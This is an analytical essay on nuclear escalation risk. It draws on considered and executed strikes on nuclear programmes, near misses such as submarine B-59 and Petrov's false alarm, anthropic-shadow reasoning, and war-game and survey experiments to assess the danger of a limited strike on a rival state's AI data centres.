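The Soviet threat to attack China was dangerous even though no attack followed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), Chinese leaders took the Soviet threats seriously once they learned that Moscow was asking other governments about a first strike. China then put its nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in its history. CNA considers the episode a rare success for nuclear coercion because China came to the negotiating table, but it also finds that the episode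 made accidental escalation much more likely. Mao Zedong and other leaders suspected that the talks were cover for a surprise nuclear attack and fled Beijing. A government that used an ultimatum to try to stop a rival's AI project could face a similar danger before any attack.

### Kahuta and Yongbyon

In the 1980s India repeatedly considered bombing Kahuta, the plant where Pakistan enriched uranium. Fuhrmann reports that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi pursued the idea in 1982 and 1984, and that her son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, took it up again in 1986–87. They hoped to carry out the raid with Israel. By one account, Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India called it off at the last minute.

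One documented reason India did not raid Kahuta is that Indian officials feared international condemnation. They also had grounds to fear Pakistan's response, since Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks a raid could well have led to war, but his judgement doesn't show that the Gandhis decided against one for that reason. Pakistan is not thought to have had a usable bomb in the early 1980s, so any fear of its response would have been of a conventional war or attacks on Indian reactors.

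In December 1988 India and Pakistan, whose clashes make up most of the modern record, agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The agreement took effect in 1991, before all three of the clashes described earlier, so those sites were formally off limits each time. The two countries' restraint after strikes on militant camps and airbases is therefore little evidence of how they would respond to an attack on a nuclear installation.

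The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994. International inspectors had found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants, and the country had announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. American intelligence thought North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but the main worry was a conventional war, with much of Seoul in range of North Korean artillery. Military planners expected hundreds of thousands of casualties.

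Fuhrmann lists the danger of war among the reasons the United States did not strike North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994. But President Clinton never had to make the final choice, because former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and opened the way to a deal. North Korea stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and its allies promised it new reactors. If the talks had failed, Clinton might have ordered the strike despite the risk. The case therefore shows that leaders can recognise a severe danger of war and still consider a strike, but not that the danger would have stopped them.

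### The proposed air strike on Cuba

The Cuban missile crisis allows a rare check on leaders' judgement of risk, because Soviet officials later revealed what an American attack would have faced. On 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba that could reach American cities. Most of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. Several switched to supporting a naval blockade over the next few days, but the Joint Chiefs still recommended a surprise air attack, with an invasion likely to follow.

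The Joint Chiefs also opposed a strike on the missiles alone, because it would leave Soviet aircraft in Cuba free to hit back. Anyone planning a limited strike has a military reason to destroy whatever could be used in retaliation, but each extra target makes the attack look more like the start of a war. Planners of an attack on a Chinese data centre could face the same question of whether to also strike the air defences around it and the missile forces that might respond.

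On 19 October Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told Kennedy he did not expect a Soviet military response if the United States stood firm over Berlin. Kennedy thought Soviet leaders could not watch the Americans kill large numbers of Russians and do nothing. He expected them to seize West Berlin, which might leave him with no good alternative to nuclear war. Two days later, the general who would have led the strike told Kennedy it would probably not destroy every missile. By then Kennedy had settled on the blockade. Fear of escalation was clearly a major reason for his choice, but doubts about whether the strike would work also counted against it, and some advisers objected to a surprise attack on moral grounds.

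The two men had much the same intelligence, and it was badly incomplete. The CIA had not confirmed that any nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, though Kennedy's advisers thought it prudent to assume that some had. It estimated that there were around 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, when there were about 42,000. In 1992 Anatoly Gribkov, a Soviet general who had helped plan the deployment, told a conference in Havana that the troops also had short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. Researchers later put the number of these weapons at nearly 100.

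Gribkov said that the local commander had at first been allowed to use these weapons without asking Moscow. Documents that came out later cast doubt on this, since the defence minister seems never to have signed the written order, and on 27 October Moscow expressly forbade their use without its permission. Officers under attack, with their communications cut, might still have fired them.

The attack that Kennedy rejected was probably more dangerous than he knew, and certainly more dangerous than LeMay believed. The short-range weapons mainly threatened an invasion force, so they might not have been used in response to an air strike on the missiles alone. But Kennedy's generals preferred a plan in which an invasion followed the air strike.

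Kennedy avoided a very dangerous strike, as strategic selection would predict, but he did so without knowing about one of its main dangers. This suggests that leaders can't filter out the worst strikes very reliably. A president who trusted LeMay's estimate would have ordered the strike, and the record of past clashes would then include it and its consequences.

### The strikes that went ahead

| Target | Attacker | Did the target state have nuclear weapons? | Its military response |
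|---|---|---|---|
| Osiraq reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | No | None at the time |
| Dimona, Israel, 1991 | Iraq | Yes, undeclared | None |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israel | No | None |
| Nuclear and military sites, Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | No | Missiles and drones at Israel, missiles at an American base in Qatar |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Israel and the United States | No | Missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states |

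Israel's raids on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 are the best examples of limited strikes that did not escalate. The attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate. Syria bulldozed what was left of its reactor, apparently to hide it from inspectors. Fuhrmann points out that each country had a single main facility and that neither was close to building a bomb. Israel could therefore destroy the target in one raid against a rival with few good ways to respond.

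Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft hit three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout, but it answered the American raid with a single attack on an airbase in Qatar, after giving warning. A ceasefire followed on 24 June. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An analyst writing in the summer of 2025, before that campaign, could have called the American raid a successful bounded strike.

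Whether the American raid of June 2025 counts as limited depends on when the case is taken to end, as it does for the two battles at Zhenbao. The attackers chose to start the second campaign, so it was not a case of retaliation escalating out of control. The second campaign still matters to a planner, because a strike that leaves a programme partly intact can give the attacker a reason to strike again. A rival's AI project could also survive the loss of one data centre.

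The only comparable strike on a nuclear-armed state in Fuhrmann's survey is Iraq's attack on Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired Scud missiles at the site but did not come close to hitting it, and the United States pressed Israel to stay out of the war. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy or damage a number of Russian long-range bombers, some of a type that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that a conventional attack on a nuclear state's valuable strategic assets need not lead to nuclear use. But Ukraine and Russia had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years, so the case does not show whether such an attack would start a war.

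Neither Iraq nor Ukraine had nuclear weapons. There seems to be no case of one nuclear-armed state openly bombing another's nuclear programme, or any technical programme of similar importance. The nearest cases are strikes that leaders considered but did not carry out: the American air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba, the American proposals against China after its 1964 test, and whatever the Soviet Union had in mind in 1969. With no strikes, the usual formula gives no upper bound on the risk, because (1 − p)^0 equals 1 for any value of p.

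### Gaps in the archives

Officials don't usually ask for studies of options they consider unthinkable. If some options were never written down because everyone expected them to end in catastrophe, the rejected strikes that historians can find are safer on average than the ones they can't. Adding the known cases to the record would correct only part of the bias, and the record would still make escalation look safer than it is.

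Leaders can also ignore an option for reasons other than its danger. Whitlark, in *All Options on the Table*, argues that only leaders who think the spread of nuclear weapons is destabilising will consider preventive force. On this view, some strikes are missing from the record because a leader wasn't very worried about the rival's programme, and those strikes need not have been unusually dangerous. Their absence would make the record smaller without making it look safer. The same may be true of AI, since a president who doubts that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance has little reason to consider striking a rival's data centres.

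Volpe is not sure that beliefs explain so much. Senior officials under President George H. W. Bush, including Dick Cheney, were deeply pessimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, yet they ruled out force against North Korea because they feared that merely discussing it could wreck their diplomacy. A historian would therefore be wrong to take their silence as a sign that nobody was tempted to use force.

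Closed files pose a different problem, because the options were recorded but researchers can't read them. Robert Johnson's full study of attacks on China was still classified when Burr and Richelson wrote, and they could find no details of the joint American and Taiwanese planning group's work. Such files could shift the inference either way. If they showed that leaders gave up feasible plans for fear of a wider war, the known clashes would look even less representative. If they showed that plans collapsed because the aircraft lacked range or an ally refused to help, strategic selection would look weaker and the record of clashes somewhat more trustworthy.

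The target's files matter more than the would-be attacker's because they may show how the target planned to respond. Soviet disclosures about Cuba made a rejected strike look more dangerous. Chinese files might do the same for the strikes considered in 1964 and 1969, or they might show that Mao would have held back. For now, most of what is known about these strikes comes from the side that considered attacking, and mainly from the United States, which declassifies more than most of its rivals.

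Memoirs and interviews fill some of these gaps, but they come from people who already know the outcome. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1988 that White House discussions of attacking China had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". But Burr and Richelson found documents showing that the Joint Chiefs drew up an attack plan and that Bundy himself sounded out the Soviet ambassador. Because accounts like his hide rejected strikes, they make strategic selection look less common than it was and the record of clashes look more representative than it is.

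Other leaders have an interest in claiming more foresight than they had. In July 1964 Mao told Japanese visitors that Russia had taken large areas of Chinese territory, and the Soviet Union walked out of talks on the border. Mao later said he was only firing "blank shots" to get a better treaty. CNA's study of the border conflict finds this explanation suspect, because Mao had a habit of presenting his mistakes as strategy. A leader who dropped a strike because of bad weather or an ally's refusal might similarly prefer to be remembered for preventing a war. If historians believe too many such accounts, they will overestimate how carefully leaders avoided danger, and therefore how much the surviving record understates that danger.

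## Near misses and the fact of survival

A near miss is an event that came close to nuclear use without reaching it. Researchers have collected dozens of possible examples, including false alarms, a lost spy plane and a submarine captain who may have ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. These incidents can show how far events went before they stopped, which a list of clashes without nuclear use cannot. A separate question is how much researchers can infer from the world's survival, since a large enough nuclear war would have left no one to study the record.

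### What a close call adds to a clean record

Hellman compares each year without a nuclear war to a coin landing tails, and argues that we can learn more from the run of 66 tails if we also know how the coin landed. If it dropped flat on tails every time, it is probably weighted heavily towards tails. There is less reason to think so if it once stood on its edge and leaned both ways before falling, even though the list of results is the same. Hellman thinks the coin teetered in October 1962 and wobbled several other times.

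Engineers use the same idea to estimate the risk of an accident that has not happened yet from a chain of conditional probabilities. In the Concorde crash of July 2000, a tyre burst after hitting debris on the runway, the burst ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. Hellman points out that, before the crash, Concorde tyres had failed 10 to 100 times as often as those on slower airliners, and that more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a fuel tank. The early steps of the chain had therefore already occurred in the fleet, and analysts could have used data on fires from other aircraft.

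Suppose an aircraft has flown 1,000 times without a crash, but a fuel tank was pierced on five of those flights. The absence of crashes shows only that the risk of a crash is probably below about 0.3% per flight. If, on other aircraft, one leak in five causes a fire and half of those fires cause a crash, the estimated risk of a crash from a pierced tank is 0.05% per flight (0.5% × 20% × 50%). Another aircraft with 1,000 safe flights and no pierced tanks would have the same upper bound, but there would be less reason for concern about this kind of accident.

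This method is harder to apply to nuclear war. Scouras notes in *Reflections* that its main successes have been with engineered systems such as nuclear power plants. In a crisis, people adapt to each other, and nobody can list in advance everything they might do. The last step, to nuclear use, also has no good equivalent of the data on fires in other aircraft. Scouras still thinks the chains are worth drawing, partly because they help experts find the step they disagree about.

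Scouras is more sceptical of calculations that compound a constant annual risk over many decades. Hellman, for example, warns that at a risk of 1% a year, a child born today would probably live to see a nuclear war. Scouras replies that the world changes too quickly to assume the risk won't fall.

### The Chatham House list

In *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 study for the British think tank Chatham House, Lewis, Williams and colleagues describe 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002. They looked for occasions when someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so through misjudgement or misperception. They therefore left out accidents with the weapons themselves, such as a bomb falling from an aircraft. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they thought the two sides had escalated as a deliberate hedge and not by mistake.

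Four of the 13 cases come from the Cuban missile crisis or the weeks after it. Others are false alarms, including one in 1979 that began with an exercise tape at the American warning centre. Two more, Kargil and a military standoff in 2001–02, involve India and Pakistan. Kargil is therefore a clash that stayed limited but, according to Lewis and colleagues, came close to escalating further.

*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report, concludes that the chance of inadvertent nuclear use has been higher than most people assumed, and that individuals repeatedly prevented it by using their own judgement, often against the rules. In September 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw what appeared to be American missile launches on his screens. Protocol required him to warn the General Staff immediately. He reported a false alarm instead, although he later admitted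 he had not been certain.

Most of the cases happened when political tension was already high. This is the most important finding for a bounded strike, because the strike itself would create tension, and officers are more likely to believe a false alarm in the hours after a missile attack than on a quiet day. The United States and China might also struggle to talk. Lewis and colleagues report that US officials tried the hotline to Beijing and could not get through, both after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a Chinese fighter collided with a US spy plane in 2001.

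### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying at least one nuclear torpedo about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Americans did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, American warships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface.

The best-known account of what followed comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the radio intelligence team on board. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes explosions next to the hull, temperatures of 45 to 50°C and air so bad that officers fainted one after another. After about four hours, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted and unable to reach Moscow. He ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo and shouted that war might already have started.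 Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface.

Arkhipov's own account, from his 1997 Moscow talk *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, differs from others in placing the dangerous moment after B-59 had surfaced. An American aircraft blinded the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired its cannon. The captain might have taken this for an attack, dived and used his weapons, but once he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov mentions no order to prepare a nuclear torpedo.

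The National Security Archive (2022), an American research institute, gives a third version from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines. Ketov said that Savitsky did panic on the surface and call for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

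Two other members of B-59's crew left accounts, which the historian Serhii Plokhy used in his book *Nuclear Folly*. Peace News, a British campaign paper, summarises them. Both men remembered an order to prepare the torpedo, given while the submarine was still submerged. One of them, the torpedo officer Anatoly Leonenko, described a second order, given after the submarine had surfaced. In his version, the crew had begun to prepare the torpedo when Arkhipov saw an American destroyer signalling an apology and stopped them.

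All of these accounts have weaknesses as evidence. Ketov was on a different submarine, and neither Orlov nor the two crew members saw what happened on the bridge. Arkhipov did, but he had reasons to say little. He thought the 1995 newspaper article that first revealed the incident was part of a plot to destroy the Soviet armed forces. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, add that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov thought an accident was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch.

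Researchers also disagree about the rules for using the torpedo. Lewis and colleagues write that captains under serious attack could launch without asking Moscow, and that on B-59 three senior officers had to agree. But Burr and Blanton repeat a story from another submarine, B-130, in which the officer responsible for the weapon told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. If that rule also applied on B-59, and the crew followed it, Savitsky's order could not have led to a launch while he was out of contact with Moscow.

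Hellman suggests that, if the reports are correct, an estimate of about 25% for the chance that B-59 would have used its torpedo is not unreasonable, since one of the two officers involved wanted to. This is a very rough guess. It could be too low if Savitsky gave the order and only Arkhipov's objection stopped him, and it is far too high if the order was never passed on from the bridge or the crew couldn't have armed the torpedo.

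The incident is troubling even in its milder versions, because Kennedy had chosen a blockade as a safer option than an air strike. He worried about the submarines. According to notes by his brother Robert, which Burr and Blanton quote, the few minutes in which his advisers discussed the practice depth charges were "the time of greatest worry". But he thought the submarines had only conventional weapons. An attacker can choose a mild action, think carefully about its risks and still not know what the people on the other side can do.

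### Two readings of the same list

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents, including B-59. It does not score how close each one came to nuclear war, because experts disagree too much. Lewis and colleagues think that several incidents came very close and that the world has been lucky. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that none since the Second World War came close, which would mean the safeguards worked.

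The risk these incidents posed depends on how many independent barriers still stood between each one and nuclear use when it ended, which a count of incidents doesn't measure. Suppose that only one barrier remained in each of the 13 Chatham House cases, and that such a barrier fails one time in five. The chance of all 13 ending without nuclear use would have been about 5%. With three independent, equally reliable barriers in each case, it would have been about 90%. The good outcomes are therefore evidence against the most alarming interpretation, but not against a milder one in which the single barrier fails one time in twenty, because the chance of it holding in all 13 cases would have been about half.

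Discovering forgotten near misses lowers the estimated risk per incident but can raise the estimated total risk. Suppose an analyst starts with the prior Beta(1, 9), which gives each incident an average 10% risk of nuclear use. Ten incidents without nuclear use lower the estimate to 5%, and twenty lower it to 3.3%. If the next few decades bring as many incidents as the last few, the analyst should expect 0.5 nuclear uses after ten near misses (10 × 5%) and 0.67 after twenty (20 × 3.3%).

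Historians can sometimes count the barriers to escalation that remained in a near miss. On the same day as the B-59 incident, the American pilot Charles Maultsby got lost near the North Pole in a U-2 spy plane and strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased him, and American fighters took off from Alaska to escort him home. Because of the crisis alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles in place of their usual ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Hellman and Lewis et al. both cite, concluded that the individual pilots' discipline was the only control left on those weapons. But the two groups of fighters never met, so that discipline was not really tested.

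Petrov's case is harder to judge. If he had passed on the warning, his superiors might have believed it and launched. They might also have waited for radar to confirm the attack, or wondered why the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Petrov's decision does not show whether these later checks would have prevented a launch, but those who say he saved the world assume that they would have failed, and those who play the incident down assume that they would have worked.

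Barriers are also less useful when the same problem can break several of them. Two barriers that each fail one time in ten will both fail one time in a hundred if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if whatever breaks one always breaks the other. The three officers on B-59 shared the same heat, bad air and lack of news from Moscow, so they gave less protection than three independent barriers would have. A conventional strike could weaken several barriers at once by putting forces on alert, cutting communications and convincing everyone in the chain of command that a larger attack was coming.

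Disagreements about barriers help explain why estimates of the risk vary so much. *Less Hollywood more car crash*, from the Cambridge research centre CRASSH, reports that one group put the annual probability of nuclear war between the United States and Russia anywhere from 0.001% to 7%, a 7,000-fold difference.

### Which near misses become known

Known near misses are a selected set. The submarine commanders left the B-59 incident out of the draft report they wrote for Moscow in December 1962, and the public heard nothing about it for more than 30 years. Lewis and colleagues warn that their 13 cases may be only the visible part of "a much larger iceberg". They found no reported case in China, but they give this little weight because China discloses so little. The United States and Britain disclose more, so they can look more accident-prone than they are.

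Undiscovered near misses would add to the number of dangerous incidents. But lists of near misses leave out the alarms that officers dismissed within seconds, when several barriers were still in place. Someone who studied only the closest calls would therefore underestimate how often barriers hold. Dramatic stories also spread more easily than dull ones. The National Security Archive says that B-59 has inspired many sensationalist accounts, and the version in which one man prevents nuclear war is much better known than the one in which the order never left the bridge.

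A near miss is, by definition, an incident that ended without nuclear use. That definition has excluded no incidents since 1945, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since then, so treating the good endings as evidence is less circular than it may seem. The larger problem is that nobody knows how many incidents are missing from the list because they stayed secret or were too minor to record.

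### Learning the wrong lesson

People often treat a near miss as a success. The management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. Participants judged a manager whose space project escaped failure by luck about as favourably as one whose project succeeded, and more favourably than one whose project failed. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who did not. A leader who remembers only that past crises ended well could make the same mistake, though these experiments were not about war.

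Lewis and colleagues describe several obstacles to learning in organisations that handle nuclear weapons. Managers tend to blame individuals, which draws attention away from faults in the system. Secrecy keeps researchers from studying many incidents. People also become overconfident because they reason from what they know and forget near misses, which they treat as "non-events".

Benoît Pelopidas, a member of the Chatham House team, develops this argument in *The unbearable lightness of luck*. He argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, and he finds it particularly acute in France. He also questions the common assumption that nuclear weapons automatically make leaders afraid enough to be careful. This matters for anyone who uses past clashes to judge how far escalation can safely go, since fear is the usual explanation for why those clashes stayed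 limited.

Others think the risk of accidental war has fallen. Wildeford (2022), in *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, counts ten accidental incidents that had some real chance of leading to a nuclear exchange. He gives a 28% chance of another between 2022 and 2032 and a 5% chance that any such incident would escalate, which makes the risk of an accidental exchange about 2% for the decade. There are good reasons to expect a decline. Warning systems have improved, the world has far fewer nuclear weapons than in the 1980s, and no widely known false alarm since 1995 has seemed as dangerous as the worst during the Cold War.

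The quiet period since 1995 is weaker evidence than it looks, because newspapers first reported the B-59 incident 33 years after it happened, and a similar incident in 2000 could still be secret. Lewis and colleagues add that more states now have nuclear weapons, some of them in tense regions. The risk on an average day may well have fallen, but a planner needs to know the risk on the day after a strike, when forces would be on alert and commanders would be looking for signs of a second attack.

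### What survivors can find in their past

A simple formula shows how strongly observer selection can distort the record that survivors study. Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some period, and Q the chance that observers remain after one. There are then three possibilities: no catastrophe (1 − P), a catastrophe that leaves observers (PQ), and a catastrophe that leaves none (P(1 − Q)). Nobody is around to study the past in the last of these, so the chance that survivors find a catastrophe in their past is:

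PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe. About 500 of them suffer one. If Q, the chance that observers survive a catastrophe, is 0.1, observers remain on 50 of those 500 planets and on the 500 that had no catastrophe. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past, so observers who took that figure for the true risk would greatly underestimate it. If Q is 0.95, observers remain on 475 of the stricken planets, and 475 of 975, or 49%, have a catastrophe in their past, which is close to the true risk.

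Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the same toy model in a 2010 paper that named this effect the anthropic shadow. They were mainly interested in natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. They measured survivors' overconfidence by dividing the true risk by the risk survivors would infer, which gives (1 − P + PQ)/Q. With P at 0.5, this ratio is 5.5 when Q is 0.1 and only 1.03 when Q is 0.95. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero.

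The same reasoning applies to the upper bound on risk inferred from a small number of clashes. Given that observers survived, the probability that a clash did not lead to nuclear war is (1 − p)/(1 − p + pQ), where p is the risk of nuclear war per clash and Q is the probability of surviving such a war. The right-hand column below uses this formula to show the highest risk per clash consistent with ten clashes that did not lead to nuclear war.

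| Chance that observers remain (Q) | Survivors with a catastrophe in their past, if P is 50% | Upper 95% bound from ten clean clashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.95 | 49% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 41% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 78% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

Observer selection therefore matters a great deal for a war that would end civilisation, but hardly at all for a limited nuclear exchange. A war in which India and Pakistan destroyed several of each other's cities would be an enormous disaster, but historians elsewhere would survive to record it. Lewis and colleagues cite research suggesting that the smoke from even a limited nuclear war could put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. If all of them died, Q, the share of humanity that survived, would still be about 0.7. If the true chance of such a catastrophe were 50%, survivors would then find one in their past about 41% of the time.

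The absence of limited nuclear exchanges since 1945 is thus a real feature of history, not an illusion of survivorship. It is also some evidence about larger wars, if many of those would begin with limited nuclear use. If limited use almost always led quickly to an all-out war that left no observers, Q would be low and this absence would be less informative.

### Whether survival is evidence of safety

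Ignoring the clean record is open to a strong objection, even for a war that nobody would survive. Suppose a man finds a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to hold one bullet or five. He spins the cylinder, points the gun at his head, pulls the trigger and survives. His chance of surviving was 5/6 with one bullet and 1/6 with five, so he should think one bullet is five times as likely as five. He could not have made this calculation if he had died, but that doesn't make it wrong. Similarly, people who have survived decades of nuclear danger have some reason to think the danger was lower than they feared.

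Whether this objection succeeds depends on how people should treat self-locating evidence, meaning evidence about who and where they are. Suppose the chance of a war that left no observers was either 10% or 50%, and the two values seemed equally likely beforehand. If survivors treat their survival as an outcome that might not have happened, its probability was 90% under the lower risk and 50% under the higher one. They should then raise their probability for the lower risk from 50% to 64%. If they take their existence for granted, they were certain to find no such war in either case, so their probability for the lower risk stays at 50%.

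Philosophers have proposed two main rules for such problems. The self-indication assumption is that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist in their situation. This rule gives 64%, because there are more survivors if the risk is low. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist. The answer then depends on the size of the universe and on who belongs to the group. If there are many planets like Earth, and the group contains only people who live after the danger, every member finds a past without catastrophe whatever the risk was, and the answer is 50%. If Earth is the only such planet, a high risk might have left nobody in the group, so survival again favours the lower risk. Survival also favours the lower risk, but less strongly, if there are many planets and the group includes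 people who lived before the danger.

The full anthropic shadow therefore requires rather special assumptions, which are hard to apply to anyone who lived through the crisis. Someone alive in September 1962 could have estimated their chance of surviving the year, so surviving it was ordinary evidence about the risk, as it was for the man with the revolver. Someone born in 1990 who has read the same history doesn't seem to have any reason to reach a different conclusion. This favours treating survival as evidence, although a few decades of it can't rule out a substantial risk.

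For a limited nuclear exchange, the choice between these rules makes almost no difference. If Q is 0.95 in the example above, survivors who find no war in their past should raise the probability they assign to the lower risk to about 64%, whether or not they take their own existence for granted.

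## War games, surveys and expert forecasts

Archives can show which strikes leaders rejected, but not how the rival would have responded. In a war game, players respond to an attack that the designer has written into the scenario. The designer can choose an attack that real leaders would avoid and present it to several teams. Because the attack happens regardless of how dangerous a leader thinks it is, this removes the strategic selection that distorts the record of real clashes. But the players know that nobody will die, and the designer also decides who plays, what they can do and when the game stops.

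### Games that change one feature

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew may explain the difference, but so might anything else that changed that month. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran one fictional crisis seven times, changing only the type of aircraft, to isolate the effect of the crew.

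He recruited 28 people with military experience and divided them at random into seven teams. Each team played American military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a hostile state shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams lost an unarmed drone. The other three lost a crewed plane, and the four people on board died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three crewed-plane teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance that they would be the three crewed-plane teams was 1 in 35. A survey experiment on military officers supported the result.

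Six of the seven teams worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation, including two of the three that recommended strikes. Strategic selection works only if leaders avoid actions they see as dangerous, but these two teams recommended strikes despite their worry.

The result offers some hope that an attack which destroys only machines would provoke a milder response. It is consistent with a real case from 2019, when Iran shot down a $130 million American drone. President Trump stressed that nobody had been on board, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. But a data centre has staff and is on the rival's own soil, and it could matter far more to a government than any single aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if repeated drone losses seriously damage a state's ability to fight. A single attack that destroyed a country's main AI project might do comparable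 damage.

A game that begins with the attack also can't show how often leaders would order it. Lin-Greenberg has since argued, in a talk described in the Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, that drones make leaders more willing to start confrontations because no crew is at risk. If drones halved the chance that a confrontation escalates but tripled the number of confrontations, there would be 50% more escalations. Anyone judging a standing threat to strike, as in MAIM, needs to estimate both the number of confrontations and the chance that each one escalates.

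In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger experiment, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. The researchers randomly varied whether the team had a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons, and whether the neighbour had one that could do the same to the team.

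| Who had the cyber weapon | Teams that put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Teams that used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The team only | 41% | 21% |
| Both sides | 38% | 11% |
| The neighbour only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side | 28% | 0% |

Many strategists had expected a state to strike early if it feared losing control of its own weapons. In the game, vulnerable teams mostly became more careful, although some gave junior commanders or automatic systems the power to launch. All the teams that used nuclear weapons had the cyber weapon, and Schneider and colleagues think it made them overconfident. A government that believed it could paralyse a rival's forces before bombing its data centres might become overconfident too.

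None of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The formula applied earlier to real clashes therefore gives an upper 95% bound of 2.6%, compared with 45% for the five clashes between regular forces. The lower figure is informative, but only about how often players like these would choose nuclear weapons in that scenario. For crises in general, 115 answers to the same scenario are closer to one case than to 115.

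The teams also made only one decision in each scenario, and no opponent responded. In the second scenario, 9% of all teams used nuclear weapons. If a real crisis forced five such decisions, each with an independent 9% risk, the chance of nuclear use would be 38%. The risk per decision might instead fall as leaders grew frightened, or rise as they lost control, and a game with one move can't show which would happen.

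Like the historical record, these results show nuclear restraint but a lack of other kinds of restraint. In the second scenario, 85% of teams ordered air attacks and 81% put nuclear forces on alert. Most real attacks between nuclear states that planners meant to be limited also led to armed retaliation. Neither the games nor the record gives planners much reason to expect that a rival would not respond to a missile strike.

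### Players and scripts

Low stakes probably make players bolder than real leaders, as Lin-Greenberg acknowledges. If so, restraint in a game is slightly more reassuring than it looks, because players showed it without the fear that is supposed to produce it. But games also leave out much of the anger and humiliation that follow a real attack and push leaders toward escalation, and nobody knows which omission matters more.

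The players are also a selected group, since they must be invited and agree to take part. In the cyber games, 71% of players were American and only 16% had nuclear expertise. If a Chinese data centre were struck, the important decisions would be China's, but Chinese officials rarely play China's leaders in Western games. The facilitators of one long-running AI game found that Americans struggled even to switch between playing Democratic and Republican presidents.

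Surveys can reach larger and more representative samples, but most respondents will never make such a decision, and they answer alone, within minutes. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), asked Americans to imagine a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would kill 100,000 civilians but avoid an invasion in which 20,000 Americans were expected to die. Nearly 60% approved of the strike. Respondents showed much less restraint than governments have since 1945, though Iran could not have replied with nuclear weapons. The finding is a reason to worry about public pressure on a leader after an attack, but it is weak evidence of what the leader would do.

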